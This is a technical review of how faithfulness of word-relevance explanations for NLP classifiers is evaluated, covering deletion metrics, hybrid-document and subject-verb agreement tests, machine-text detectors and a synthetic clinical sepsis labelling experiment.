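In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness by two conditions. The relevance scores must predict the effect of a change to the input within a stated margin, and the change must be of a kind that the model's training covered. They call the second condition validity. By this definition, a fall in probability after words are deleted is not evidence about faithfulness if the model's training didn't cover such deletions. They work at Guide Labs, and the paper describes the company's model, Steerling-8B.

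Steerling-8B meets the second condition because it is trained mainly to restore masked text. Training masks a random share of each text's tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to predict the masked tokens. A masked word is therefore a normal input. A token's relevance is how much the model's score for its output falls when a mask replaces that token.

The drawback is that developers have to build the model this way. Madsen and colleagues think the constraints can be added later but with weaker guarantees, so their proposal offers little to someone who has to check an existing model. They report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison can't show how much masking alone lowers performance, since Steerling-8B also differs from the other models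 in design and amount of training.

The results of masking can be ambiguous even when the model is familiar with masked text. A model trained to fill gaps may infer a missing word from its neighbours, so masking "superb" in "a superb meal, we loved every bite" might change the prediction little. Masking one word at a time also still misses cases like "fever" and "infection", where either word is enough to support the prediction.

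### Better scores without better explanations

A program can calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so it can also search for the words that give the best values. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2023) does this with beam search, which builds many possible rankings word by word and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. Its explanations did very well on the two scores compared with established methods such as LIME. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use a method that does not optimise these scores if they really measured the quality of an explanation.

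They answer that a definition of a good explanation and a test of one are interchangeable. One can turn any test into a method by searching for explanations that score well on it, and any method into a test by scoring explanations on how closely they match its output. So a test cannot independently confirm an explanation that was found by searching for a high score on that same test. A high comprehensiveness score is informative if the method found its words without using deletion, but otherwise it mainly shows that the search worked.

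Hase, Xie and Bansal had also compared search methods with established ones such as LIME and integrated gradients. On six text classification datasets, only a search they designed themselves consistently found better explanations than random search, which tries random selections of words and keeps the best. Random search isn't based on a theory of how the model works, but it chooses explanations using the same measure that is later used to evaluate them.

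Some methods have a milder version of this advantage in other comparisons. One of the methods that Walker and Ewetz tested scores relevance by replacing sentences with end-of-text markers and measuring the fall in the answer's probability, which is nearly the same operation as the test. On the multi-step questions, with Llama 3 8B and without Walker and Ewetz's improvement, its area was 0.341, compared with 0.474 for integrated gradients. But ReAGent scored 0.358 with a different kind of replacement, so sharing the end-of-text marker can't explain the whole gap. *Sentence-Level Attribution* warns of the same circularity, and its comparison with methods that have access to the model's internals leaves out token probabilities as a measure because some of those methods use them to compute their scores.

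Changing the model can also raise the scores, even when the explanations stay the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, named after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Their method works because full texts, selected words and leftover words look different, so a model can learn to recognise which it has received.

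Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary review a 0.80 probability of being positive, and an explanation selects the words "the" and "was". An engineer could add a component that detects deletion tests and makes the classifier return 0.99 when it receives only the selected words and 0.01 when it receives the review without them. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.79 and sufficiency −0.19, both excellent scores. But the classifier would treat every ordinary review exactly as before, so "the" and "was" would be no more relevant to its predictions.

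Hsia and colleagues greatly raised both scores in much this way, without changing the models' predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. They also examined EVAL-X, which judges the selected words using a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Its designers wanted to prevent explanation methods from encoding the label in their choice of words, but Hsia and colleagues found that a simple method could still encode the label and raise its EVAL-X score arbitrarily.

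Few developers would deliberately build such a classifier, but differences in training could also raise or lower the scores by accident, because the scores depend on how a classifier handles masked texts, and its predictions on complete texts do not determine that. Training on masked texts would reduce this risk, but would not stop a developer who wanted to cheat.

### Testing the metrics

Researchers can at least check whether a metric distinguishes a reasonable explanation from a random one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) call this ability diagnosticity in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They pair a relatively faithful explanation with a random one and count how often the metric rates the first as more faithful. If it does so in 90 of 100 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.9. A metric that rated explanations at random would score about 0.5. Comprehensiveness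 and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other metrics they tested and required fewer runs of the model.

This is the best argument for continuing to use the two scores, since they would be unlikely to separate explanations from random words so reliably if they mostly reflected damage to the text. But a metric that passes this check may still fail to show which of two plausible explanation methods is more faithful, which is the comparison researchers usually want to make. The check also needs explanations known to be more faithful than random ones, and for ordinary networks the obvious candidates come from the same methods that the metric is supposed to judge.

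Researchers can also check whether different metrics agree. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychology. According to Shanklin and colleagues, they found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

A poor result may also come from how the model's output is measured. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked for this in a study of features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They made pairs of sentences by removing the one word that expressed sentiment, or by adding a clause that expressed it. The model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction for 77% of the removals and 70% of the additions. Their measure was informative but noisy, so even correct relevance scores would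 not have matched it perfectly.

The relevance scores were also better at identifying which internal features had changed when an edit added sentiment than when it removed it. The AUROC was 0.79 when a clause added sentiment, but only 0.52 when an edit removed the sentiment word. AUROC is the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores for internal features are different from scores for words, so this result may not carry over to heatmaps. But it suggests that scores that reflect what is present may be of little use for identifying the effect of removing it, which is how a deletion test uses them.

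### Metrics that reverse one another's rankings

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders, as the review "Great, not bad" showed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that a third metric, infidelity, can also reverse the ranking given by either of them. It uses the relevance scores as numerical predictions. If two words have scores of 0.3 and 0.1, deleting both should lower the output by 0.4. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions:

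$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here φ is the list of relevance scores, I is a random change to the input, s is the model's output, and lower is better.

Their proof uses an invented model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features different scores, and the program selects the two highest-scored features to calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

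| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The first has a perfect infidelity score because it gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone. But features 1 and 2 together produce an output of only 1 without the other two, so they are a poor selection by both of the other metrics. The model is fairly ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output, but each feature's effect depends on which others are present. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur with real models.

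Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why metrics disagree. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share the idea but make it precise in different ways, or they may measure the same thing with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason fits best. They call faithfulness incompletely specified because it requires an explanation's claim about the model to be true, but a bare list of words leaves open whether the claim is that the words were necessary for the prediction or sufficient for it.

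To support this, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to try, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The metrics differ in these choices. Because each rewritten version gives exactly the same ranking as the original, the researchers conclude that the metrics define different quantities and are not just inaccurate estimates of one.

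Shanklin and colleagues quote an opposing view from a 2025 study of such metrics by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The exact match does not refute this, because a metric could fit the common form perfectly and still be a poor test, for example if it replaced every deleted word with the same arbitrary word.

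*Sentence-Level Attribution* provides a case where the metrics do seem to be different instruments for the same job. It uses three ways to judge whether a new answer preserves the original sentence: whether the answer logically implies it, how similar the wording and meaning are, and how probable the model finds the original tokens. The table shows how much better the selected prompt sentences preserved the original than the remaining ones did, when Gemma 2 9B wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Higher is better:

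| Source of the explanation | Logical implication | Similarity | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, asked about its own answer | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| A version of LIME | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| The paper's own method | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| Matching words in the facts and the answer | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

Gemma's explanation of its own answer ranks first by logical implication but below word matching by the other two measures. This is probably because similarity and token probability are higher when wording is repeated, and word matching selects the facts whose wording the answer repeats. It would be odd to attribute the reversal to different uses for the explanation, since all three measures are meant to detect whether the same content survived. Shanklin and colleagues allow for measurement errors like this in principle,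 and accept that some choices, such as what should replace a deleted feature, could belong to either the definition or the measurement.

The high scores for the classifier that detects deletion tests are correct if the explanation is supposed to describe the classifier's behaviour on all inputs, including fragments, because it does respond to fragments that way. The same scores are badly wrong if the explanation is supposed to describe how the classifier reads ordinary reviews. Specifying the claim therefore comes first, but a deletion test can still measure a specified claim well or badly. Most people who ask for an explanation want to know about ordinary texts, so damage from deletion usually causes a measurement error, not a harmless difference in definition.

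Shanklin and colleagues show how having a specific use in mind can narrow the choice. Their example is a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining refused loans. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the applicant's characteristics. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two characteristics 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the score by 4. If that figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

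Changing one characteristic at a time would be the better guide here, though it would fail if either problem alone were enough to cause the full penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat such combinations, but they do argue for a particular reference. Since the notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan, they would compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. Official guidance for lenders includes a similar comparison. A film review has no equivalent of the borderline applicant, so the task has no rule for what a researcher should put in place of "superb".

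## Hybrid documents and subject-verb agreement as automatic tests

The tests by Poerner and colleagues leave every sentence intact, so no one has to decide what should replace a deleted word. One test mixes sentences from different documents, so that the evidence for each label should be in a known part of the mixture. The other uses ordinary sentences in which grammar indicates where the evidence should be. A program can run both tests on thousands or millions of texts.

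### Sentences from different documents

For the hybrid-document test, a program splits the test documents into sentences, shuffles the sentences and joins them ten at a time into hybrid documents. Each word keeps the label of the document it came from. The network classifies each hybrid document, and the explanation method scores every word's relevance to the predicted label. The method gets a hit if its highest-scored word came from a document with that label.

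Here is an invented hybrid of four sentences instead of ten:

| Sentence | Label of the review it came from |
|---|---|
| The staff were lovely | Positive |
| We waited an hour | Negative |
| Parking was a nightmare | Positive |
| The soup was cold | Negative |

If the network labels this text negative, a method gets a hit for ranking "cold" highest but not for ranking "nightmare" highest, because the sentence containing "nightmare" came from a customer who liked the restaurant overall. Half the words come from negative reviews, so choosing a word at random would get a hit half the time.

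In symbols, the rule is

$$\text{hit}(\phi, X) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,y(X, \text{rmax}(X,\phi)) = f(X)\,\right]$$

Here X is the hybrid document, f(X) is the predicted label, rmax(X, φ) is the position of the word that method φ scores highest for that label, and y is the label of the document that a word came from. The expression equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. A method's accuracy is the average of this value over all the hybrids. Researchers in computer vision call this kind of test a pointing game.

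Poerner and colleagues made hybrids from Yelp reviews and from 20 Newsgroups. They treated reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. For each collection, they trained a convolutional network (CNN) and four recurrent networks: a GRU, an LSTM and a "Quasi" version of each. These networks correctly classified about 95% to 97% of ordinary reviews and 70% to 74% of ordinary newsgroup posts.

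Sometimes a network gave a hybrid a label that none of its ten sentences had, which made a hit impossible. Poerner and colleagues discarded these hybrids, which made up less than 0.1% of the Yelp set but 14% to 20% of the newsgroup set. About 7,550 Yelp hybrids and 3,000 to 3,200 newsgroup hybrids remained for each network.

### The subject of a verb

Hybrid documents suit tasks that a network can solve by finding short, informative phrases. To test explanations that involve connections between more distant words, Poerner and colleagues used subject-verb agreement. A network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", for example, it should predict a singular verb such as "encourages", because "link" is singular.

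They defined two kinds of hit:

$$\text{hit}_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{1}\left[\text{rmax}(X,\phi) = \text{target}(X)\right] \qquad \text{hit}_{\text{feat}} = \mathbb{1}\left[\text{feat}(X, \text{rmax}(X,\phi)) = f(X)\right]$$

An explanation scores a target hit when its highest-scored word is the verb's subject, which a grammatical parser finds automatically. Target hits are counted only when the network's prediction is correct. An explanation scores a feature hit when its highest-scored word is any noun with the predicted number (singular or plural), even if the prediction is wrong. In the example, "link" would earn both hits, while "editor" would earn only a feature hit.

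The networks were the four recurrent types, trained again for this task. They predicted the verb's number correctly 98.5% to 99.1% of the time, which left about 1.4 million correct predictions and 20,000 wrong ones to explain.

### How LIMSSE computes its scores

Poerner and colleagues designed LIMSSE because LIME samples words without regard to their order, and these networks depend on word order. LIMSSE cuts 3,000 runs of one to six consecutive words from the text and records the network's output for each run. It then looks for one weight per word, so that the weights of the words in a run add up as closely as possible to the network's output for it:

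$$\hat{v} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{n=1}^{3000} \left(z_n \cdot v - o(Z_n)\right)^2$$

Zₙ is the nth run, and o(Zₙ) is the network's output for the label, either the raw score or the probability. The list zₙ has a 1 for each word of the text that is in the run and a 0 for every other word. The weights v̂ are the relevance scores. The black-box version, which has only the predicted labels, fits the weights with a different error measure.

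### Results on the networks of 2018

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the networks. The agreement columns cover correct predictions only.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Verb's subject | Noun with the predicted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, raw score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.74–0.82 |
| LIMSSE, black-box | 0.78–0.84 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.51–0.56 |
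| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91–0.95 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85–0.94 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 | 0.19–0.63 | 0.22–0.73 |
| Deleting one word | 0.61–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66–0.67 | 0.76–0.77 |

Random choice does much better on Yelp because there are only two labels. The network normally predicts the label that most of the sentences have, so most words are in the right part of the text. With 20 newsgroups, only about two sentences in ten belong to the predicted topic. The raw accuracies are therefore misleading. On the GRU, for example, LIMSSE scored 0.94 on Yelp and 0.85 on the newsgroups, but both scores are about 81% of the way from the random score to a perfect one.

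Some methods did worse than random choice on Yelp. With the GRU, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.61, compared with 0.69 for random words. Poerner and colleagues attribute the norm's poor results to its lack of a sign. With the CNN, deleting one word at a time scored 0.61, compared with 0.66 for random words. The likely problem is duplicate evidence, as in the "fever" and "infection" example, because a hybrid may contain several positive phrases.

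In eight of the ten combinations of network and collection, at least one version of LIMSSE that used numerical outputs had the best score. On subject-verb agreement, however, LIMSSE found the subject about as often as a method that always chose the last word, while LRP found it 86% to 91% of the time.

A sentence from the experiment, about the return of Christianity to a group of islands, helps explain the difference. Its subject is "information", but about a dozen words, including the singular nouns "return" and "religion", come between the subject and the verb "is". The runs of words that LIMSSE cuts out are too short to show how the two are connected, and it highlighted singular nouns throughout the sentence. LIMSSE therefore succeeds on hybrid documents partly because the method and the test both assume that the evidence is in short, self-contained phrases. Poerner and colleagues recommended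 LRP and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, but LIMSSE only for the kind that short phrases can solve.

The agreement results also support their objection to deletion tests. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros found the subject 85% to 91% of the time, while deleting the word found it only 79% to 81%. They suggest that deletion interferes more with the sentence's grammar.

### Exceptions to the answer keys

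Neither answer key is always right. A positive review may contain complaints, like the one about parking, and will almost certainly contain neutral sentences. In "few if any events in history [are]", "few" already signals a plural verb. If the network relied on "few", a faithful explanation would rank it first but get neither kind of hit, because "few" is neither the subject nor a noun.

The discarded newsgroup hybrids reveal a related problem, because in them the network found evidence for a topic in ten sentences that all came from other topics. It could also rely on such sentences when a hybrid does contain one from the predicted topic, and the test would then penalise an explanation that faithfully pointed to them. The discards do not make the test useless, though. If all 20 topics were equally common, ten random sentences would cover about eight of them, so a network that guessed at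 random would name an absent topic about 60% of the time.

Hybrid documents are also unlike the coherent documents the networks learnt from. Each sentence is intact, but the text as a whole makes no sense. This disrupts the text less than a missing verb does, but it could matter for a classifier that follows an argument from one sentence to the next.

The pointing game also ignores every word except the highest-scored one. For one Yelp hybrid, LRP and LIMSSE both got a hit, although LRP concentrated its scores on fewer words and looked cleaner. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) use more of the explanation in a version they call the Sequence Pointing Game. They join segments of equal length from texts with different labels, using only texts the model classified correctly and most confidently. For each label, they measure the share of positive relevance in the matching segment.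 This selection of texts reduces the problem of neutral or contradictory passages, though even a confidently classified review can contain a complaint.

With an ordinary BERT classifier for news topics, Shapley value sampling put 83% of the positive relevance in the right segment, and LIME put 80% there. On film reviews, these figures fell to 71% and 60%. Attention scored exactly 50% on every dataset, which is expected with two segments because attention weights don't depend on the label being explained.

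Wang and colleagues also report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which sometimes give very different results from the Sequence Pointing Game. They redesigned BERT so that its calculation for each text reduces to multiplying the input once by a set of weights. When they explained this model's predictions on film reviews by multiplying gradients by embeddings, comprehensiveness was 61.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 36.0 for the Shapley method. But both methods scored close to 50% on the Sequence Pointing Game, at 53.0% and 52.1%. A method can therefore find words whose removal changes the prediction but fail to separate the evidence for one label from the evidence for another.

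The idea also works for inputs other than documents. *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) mixes the facts available for a question with unrelated ones. If the model still answers correctly, an explanation method gets a hit when its highest-scored fact is from the original set.

### The agreement test on transformers

The networks that Poerner and colleagues tested were small even for 2018, and most language models since then have used a different design, the transformer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, repeated the agreement test on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 with about 29,000 natural sentences. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb. A method got a hit if either of its two highest-scored tokens belonged to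 the subject. These are the results for the smallest model they used from each family:

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × embedding | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP all divide the model's output among the input tokens, but they treat parts of the transformer differently. LRP and ALTI-Logit treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, while AttnLRP also passes relevance back through the calculation that produced them. ALTI-Logit also stops at the layers that process each token separately. AttnLRP was the best method on the larger BERT and Llama models, and ALTI-Logit was the best on the larger GPT-2. These models share most of their components,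 and Arras and colleagues do not know why the best method depends on the model family. A user therefore cannot assume that the best method for one language model will be the best for another.

Arras and colleagues also found a serious mistake in an earlier benchmark. Its answer key marked the first subject in the sentence, even when that subject belonged to a different verb. Each sentence scores 1 if the subject comes first in the ranking, ½ if it comes second, and so on, and the scores are averaged. For GPT-2 small, the earlier study reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81 with their own key. Their key comes from a parser, which also makes some mistakes, but they do not expect these to affect the comparison noticeably.

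Another of their measures failed for a different reason. It assumed that only the subject should get a positive score, and by this standard most methods did worse than random numbers. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption was wrong, which seems sensible, since other words can also count in favour of a singular verb. Without the random baseline, they might have blamed the explanation methods.

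### Human expectations in the answer key

Bastings and colleagues object that tests like these still use human reasoning in place of ground truth. Nobody marks individual words, but a person has decided that a network should find evidence for "positive" in positive reviews and should choose a verb's number based on its subject. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) explicitly relies on such reasoning, stating that the subject should receive a higher score for the verb form that agrees with it than for the form that does not, because this would be "in line with human intuition".

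High scores on these tests do not prove that an explanation method describes the network. In the agreement test, the grammatical parser used as an explanation method would get a target hit for every correct prediction, whatever the network had relied on, because the same parser determines which word counts as the target. On hybrid documents, a list of words typical of each label would probably do well too.

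The wrong predictions provide a partial safeguard. If the network predicts a plural verb for a singular subject, the subject cannot count as a feature hit, so the parser would fail. When predictions were wrong, LRP's highest-scored word was a noun with the wrongly predicted number 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 12% to 13% for random words. This suggests that LRP often found the noun that caused the error, although a method that picked any noun with the predicted number would also pass.

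Poerner and colleagues argued in 2018 that an imperfect answer key can still be used to rank methods. That depends on the size of the gap between the methods and on how each is affected by exceptions, the sentences where the network relies on a word other than the subject. On the GRU, LRP chose the subject in 90% of sentences and LIMSSE in 62%. For LIMSSE to be as faithful as LRP, at least 14% of sentences would have to be exceptions, and LIMSSE would have to be right and LRP wrong in every one of those, which is unlikely. But cell decomposition chose the subject in 84% of sentences, so exceptions in only 3% could erase its gap with LRP. The test is therefore good evidence for large differences between methods, but not for small ones.

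Bastings and colleagues also complain that evaluations with different stand-ins for the ground truth have led to "divergent recommendations". For example, Poerner and colleagues found that the gradient norm performed poorly, while Bastings and colleagues, who planted tokens in the training data to get a firmer answer key, found it the best choice for BERT. But the results of Arras and colleagues suggest that the network matters as well as the answer key. In their agreement test, the gradient norm tied for first on the smaller BERT model, while multiplying the gradient by the embedding did badly. The planted tokens also put the gradient norm ahead of that method for BERT, so two quite different answer keys produced the same order once the type of network was the same.

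### Detectors of machine-generated text

People know much better which words make a review positive than what distinguishes ChatGPT's writing from a person's. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) used hybrid documents to evaluate explanations of detectors' decisions, and also tested whether the explanations helped people.

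They used 305 answers to questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT, and three detectors. Two were versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.92. The third was a reduced, faster version of DetectGPT, which needs no training on labelled examples and had an accuracy of 0.74. The explanation methods were SHAP, LIME and Anchor. An Anchor explanation is a set of words whose presence makes the prediction likely to stay the same when other words change. Because Anchor does not rank these words, its score for each hybrid was the share of the words in the set that came from documents with the predicted label.

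| Detector | Random | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's answers | 0.635 | 0.605 | 0.681 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2's output | 0.484 | 0.402 | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| DetectGPT | 0.577 | 0.631 | 0.596 | 0.635 |
| Average | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |

On average, SHAP was clearly the best and LIME was no better than random choice. However, the test may not be valid for the GPT-2 detector. Its random score was 0.484, which means that slightly less than half the words came from documents with the label the detector chose, so the label hardly depended on which kind of text made up most of the hybrid. Perhaps a few human-written sentences were enough to make the detector choose "human", in which case the answer key could still be right. But the detector may have reacted to the jumbled order of the sentences, and then no individual word would be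 the correct answer.

Deletion was even less informative. For texts that the detectors had classified correctly, removing SHAP's top ten words lowered accuracy by 50.4% and removing LIME's by 46.9%, but removing ten random words lowered it by 51.2%. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that a missing word may itself be a useful sign of human writing. A detector that has learnt this will respond to any deletion, even of an unimportant word.

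They also tested whether the explanations were stable by explaining the same text several times. Agreement was 0.70 for SHAP, 0.16 for Anchor and 0.14 for LIME, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In another test, a language model rewrote the end of a text until the detector changed its prediction. SHAP gave the new ending a higher average score than the unchanged beginning in 77% of cases, compared with 59% for LIME and 29% for Anchor.

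The user experiment had 36 participants with a background in computer science, each of whom saw one explanation method and one detector. They studied a set of texts with the detector's predictions, then guessed its predictions for a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and guessed again for the second. As in Hase and Bansal's design, participants never saw explanations for the texts whose predictions they had to guess. The researchers paired texts with similar explanations across the two sets, so that participants had a fair chance to apply what they had learnt. Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

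| Method | Average on hybrid documents | Correct guesses before explanations | Correct guesses after explanations | "Will help me predict the detector's behaviour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.692 | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 0.589 | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.51 |
| LIME | 0.546 | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.31 |

The ratings would have been a poor way to choose a method, because LIME had the highest ratings but made people almost ten percentage points worse at predicting the detector's decisions. This was the only statistically significant change. Participants also rated LIME highest when asked whether they understood why the detector had made a decision and how it worked. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that some may have confused understanding the detector with understanding how human and machine writing differ.

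The hybrid-document scores put the three methods in the same order as the changes in participants' accuracy. This only weakly supports the automatic test, because two random rankings of three methods would match one time in six, and the small gains for SHAP and Anchor could be due to chance. The two measures disagree for DetectGPT, where LIME and SHAP scored almost the same on the hybrids, but accuracy fell by 11 points among participants who saw LIME and by only one point among those who saw SHAP. These groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, or it might come from how the explanations looked, since LIME showed only ten words while SHAP coloured the whole text. A pointing game that checks only the highest-scored word could not detect this difference in display.

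## Recovering a known labelling rule from clinical text

In the tests using hybrid documents and subject-verb agreement, the expected answers depend on an assumption about where a network should find its evidence. Sushil and colleagues could be more certain of what determined their labels, because they labelled 70,000 artificial clinical documents by a rule they had written. They then trained networks to predict the labels and checked whether their explanation method would produce something like the rule.

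### How the documents got their labels

Sushil and colleagues collected sentences from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive care records. Some sentences contained a term for an infection, some contained a term for an inflammatory response, and some contained neither. They then combined 17 sentences into each document, so the text is real clinical prose but the documents don't describe actual patients. About 20,000 of the documents contained no infection or response terms.

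A document counts as septic if it mentions an infection without negating it and also mentions at least two inflammatory responses without negating them. All other documents are non-septic. In symbols, the rule is

$$\text{septic} \iff I = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_j r_j \geq 2$$

Here I is 1 if the text mentions an infection without negating it, and rⱼ is 1 if the text mentions response j without negating it. This rule labelled 49% of the documents as septic.

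These short invented documents show how the rule works. Tachypnea is rapid breathing and hyperglycemia is high blood sugar:

| Document | Infection | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound infection treated. Tachypnea overnight. Hyperglycemia on admission. | Yes | 2 | Septic |
| No wound infection. Tachypnea overnight. Hyperglycemia on admission. | Negated | 2 | Non-septic |
| Wound infection treated. Tachypnea overnight. No hyperglycemia. | Yes | 1 | Non-septic |

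The rule also gives each document gold terms, the terms in the text that determine its label. For the document in the top row, these are "infection", "tachypnea" and "hyperglycemia". If the network has learnt the rule, an explanation method should rank these terms highest. Gold terms serve the same purpose as words marked by annotators, but a program finds them, and they did determine the label.

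Sushil and colleagues detected negation with CLAMP, a software toolkit for clinical text, so the labels depend on CLAMP's output, including its errors. If CLAMP regularly missed the negation in some unusual phrase, documents with that phrase would count as mentioning an infection, and a network could learn to reproduce the error. This part of the labelling rule is therefore much harder to state than "at least two responses".

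Repeating the experiment requires access to MIMIC-III. On their code page, *rnn_expl_rules*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans offer their sepsis data only to people who can prove they have this access.

### From gradients to a list of rules

The networks were four LSTMs with different memory and word embedding sizes. Sushil and colleagues explained them with UNRAVEL, their method for learning rules over skipgrams.

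UNRAVEL first scores each word by taking the dot product of its gradient and embedding. Positive scores favour "septic". Suppose the scores in "No signs of infection" are −0.8 for "no", 0.2 for "infection" and zero for the other two words. The skipgram "no infection" then gets the average of its two words' scores, (−0.8 + 0.2)/2 = −0.3. If the cut-off between a weak and a strong score is 0.25, "no infection" is strongly negative and "infection" on its own is weakly positive. "Negative infection" gets zero because the sentence doesn't contain it.

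UNRAVEL keeps the most important skipgrams and puts each document into a table. For three invented documents, the table might look like this, with two signs for a strong score and one for a weak score:

| Document | "infection" | "no infection" | "hyperglycemia" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ++ | 0 | ++ | Septic |
| B | + | −− | ++ | Non-septic |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | Non-septic |

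A rule learner then searches the table for combinations of levels that go with the same output. From these three rows, it might learn that a document is septic if "infection" is strongly positive, and non-septic otherwise. The last column contains the network's outputs rather than the correct labels, so the rules should describe the network's mistakes too. The rules form a decision list, which a reader goes down in order, applying the first rule that fits.

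The skipgrams let a rule refer to phrases, which matters in medicine. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* gives "chronic kidney disease" as an example of a term that single-token scores fail to capture, because they emphasise isolated words or function words.

### Three ways to check the explanations

Since Sushil and colleagues knew the labelling rule, they could check more than one stage of UNRAVEL. They compared the highest-scored words in each document with its gold terms, which tests the relevance scores before any rules exist. They also measured fidelity, which is how often the finished rule list gives the same output as the network, and read the rules to see whether they resembled the labelling rule. Fidelity is the only one of these checks that doesn't use the labelling rule, so it works equally well on ordinary data, where that rule is unknown.

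Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, in *Rule induction for global explanation of neural classifiers*, a poster on the same experiment, give these percentages for the four networks. The baseline is a rule list learnt directly from the text, without gradients:

| Size of memory | Size of embedding | Network's accuracy | Fidelity of baseline rules | Fidelity of UNRAVEL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 96.54 | 76.10 | 98.90 |
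| 100 | 50 | 95.50 | 78.17 | 99.46 |
| 50 | 100 | 92.00 | 83.89 | 99.97 |
| 50 | 50 | 92.43 | 84.96 | 98.26 |

UNRAVEL's rules reproduced nearly all of the networks' outputs, 13 to 23 percentage points more than the baseline did. The gap was largest for the two most accurate networks, whose outputs the baseline reproduced least often.

The relevance scores matched the gold terms much less well. With dot products, the overlap was roughly 35% to 50% for three of the networks and lowest for the most accurate network. The network with a memory of 50 and an embedding of 100 had nearly twice that lowest overlap, although it was 4.5 points less accurate. With the L2 norm of the gradient instead, the most accurate network's overlap was only 17.8%.

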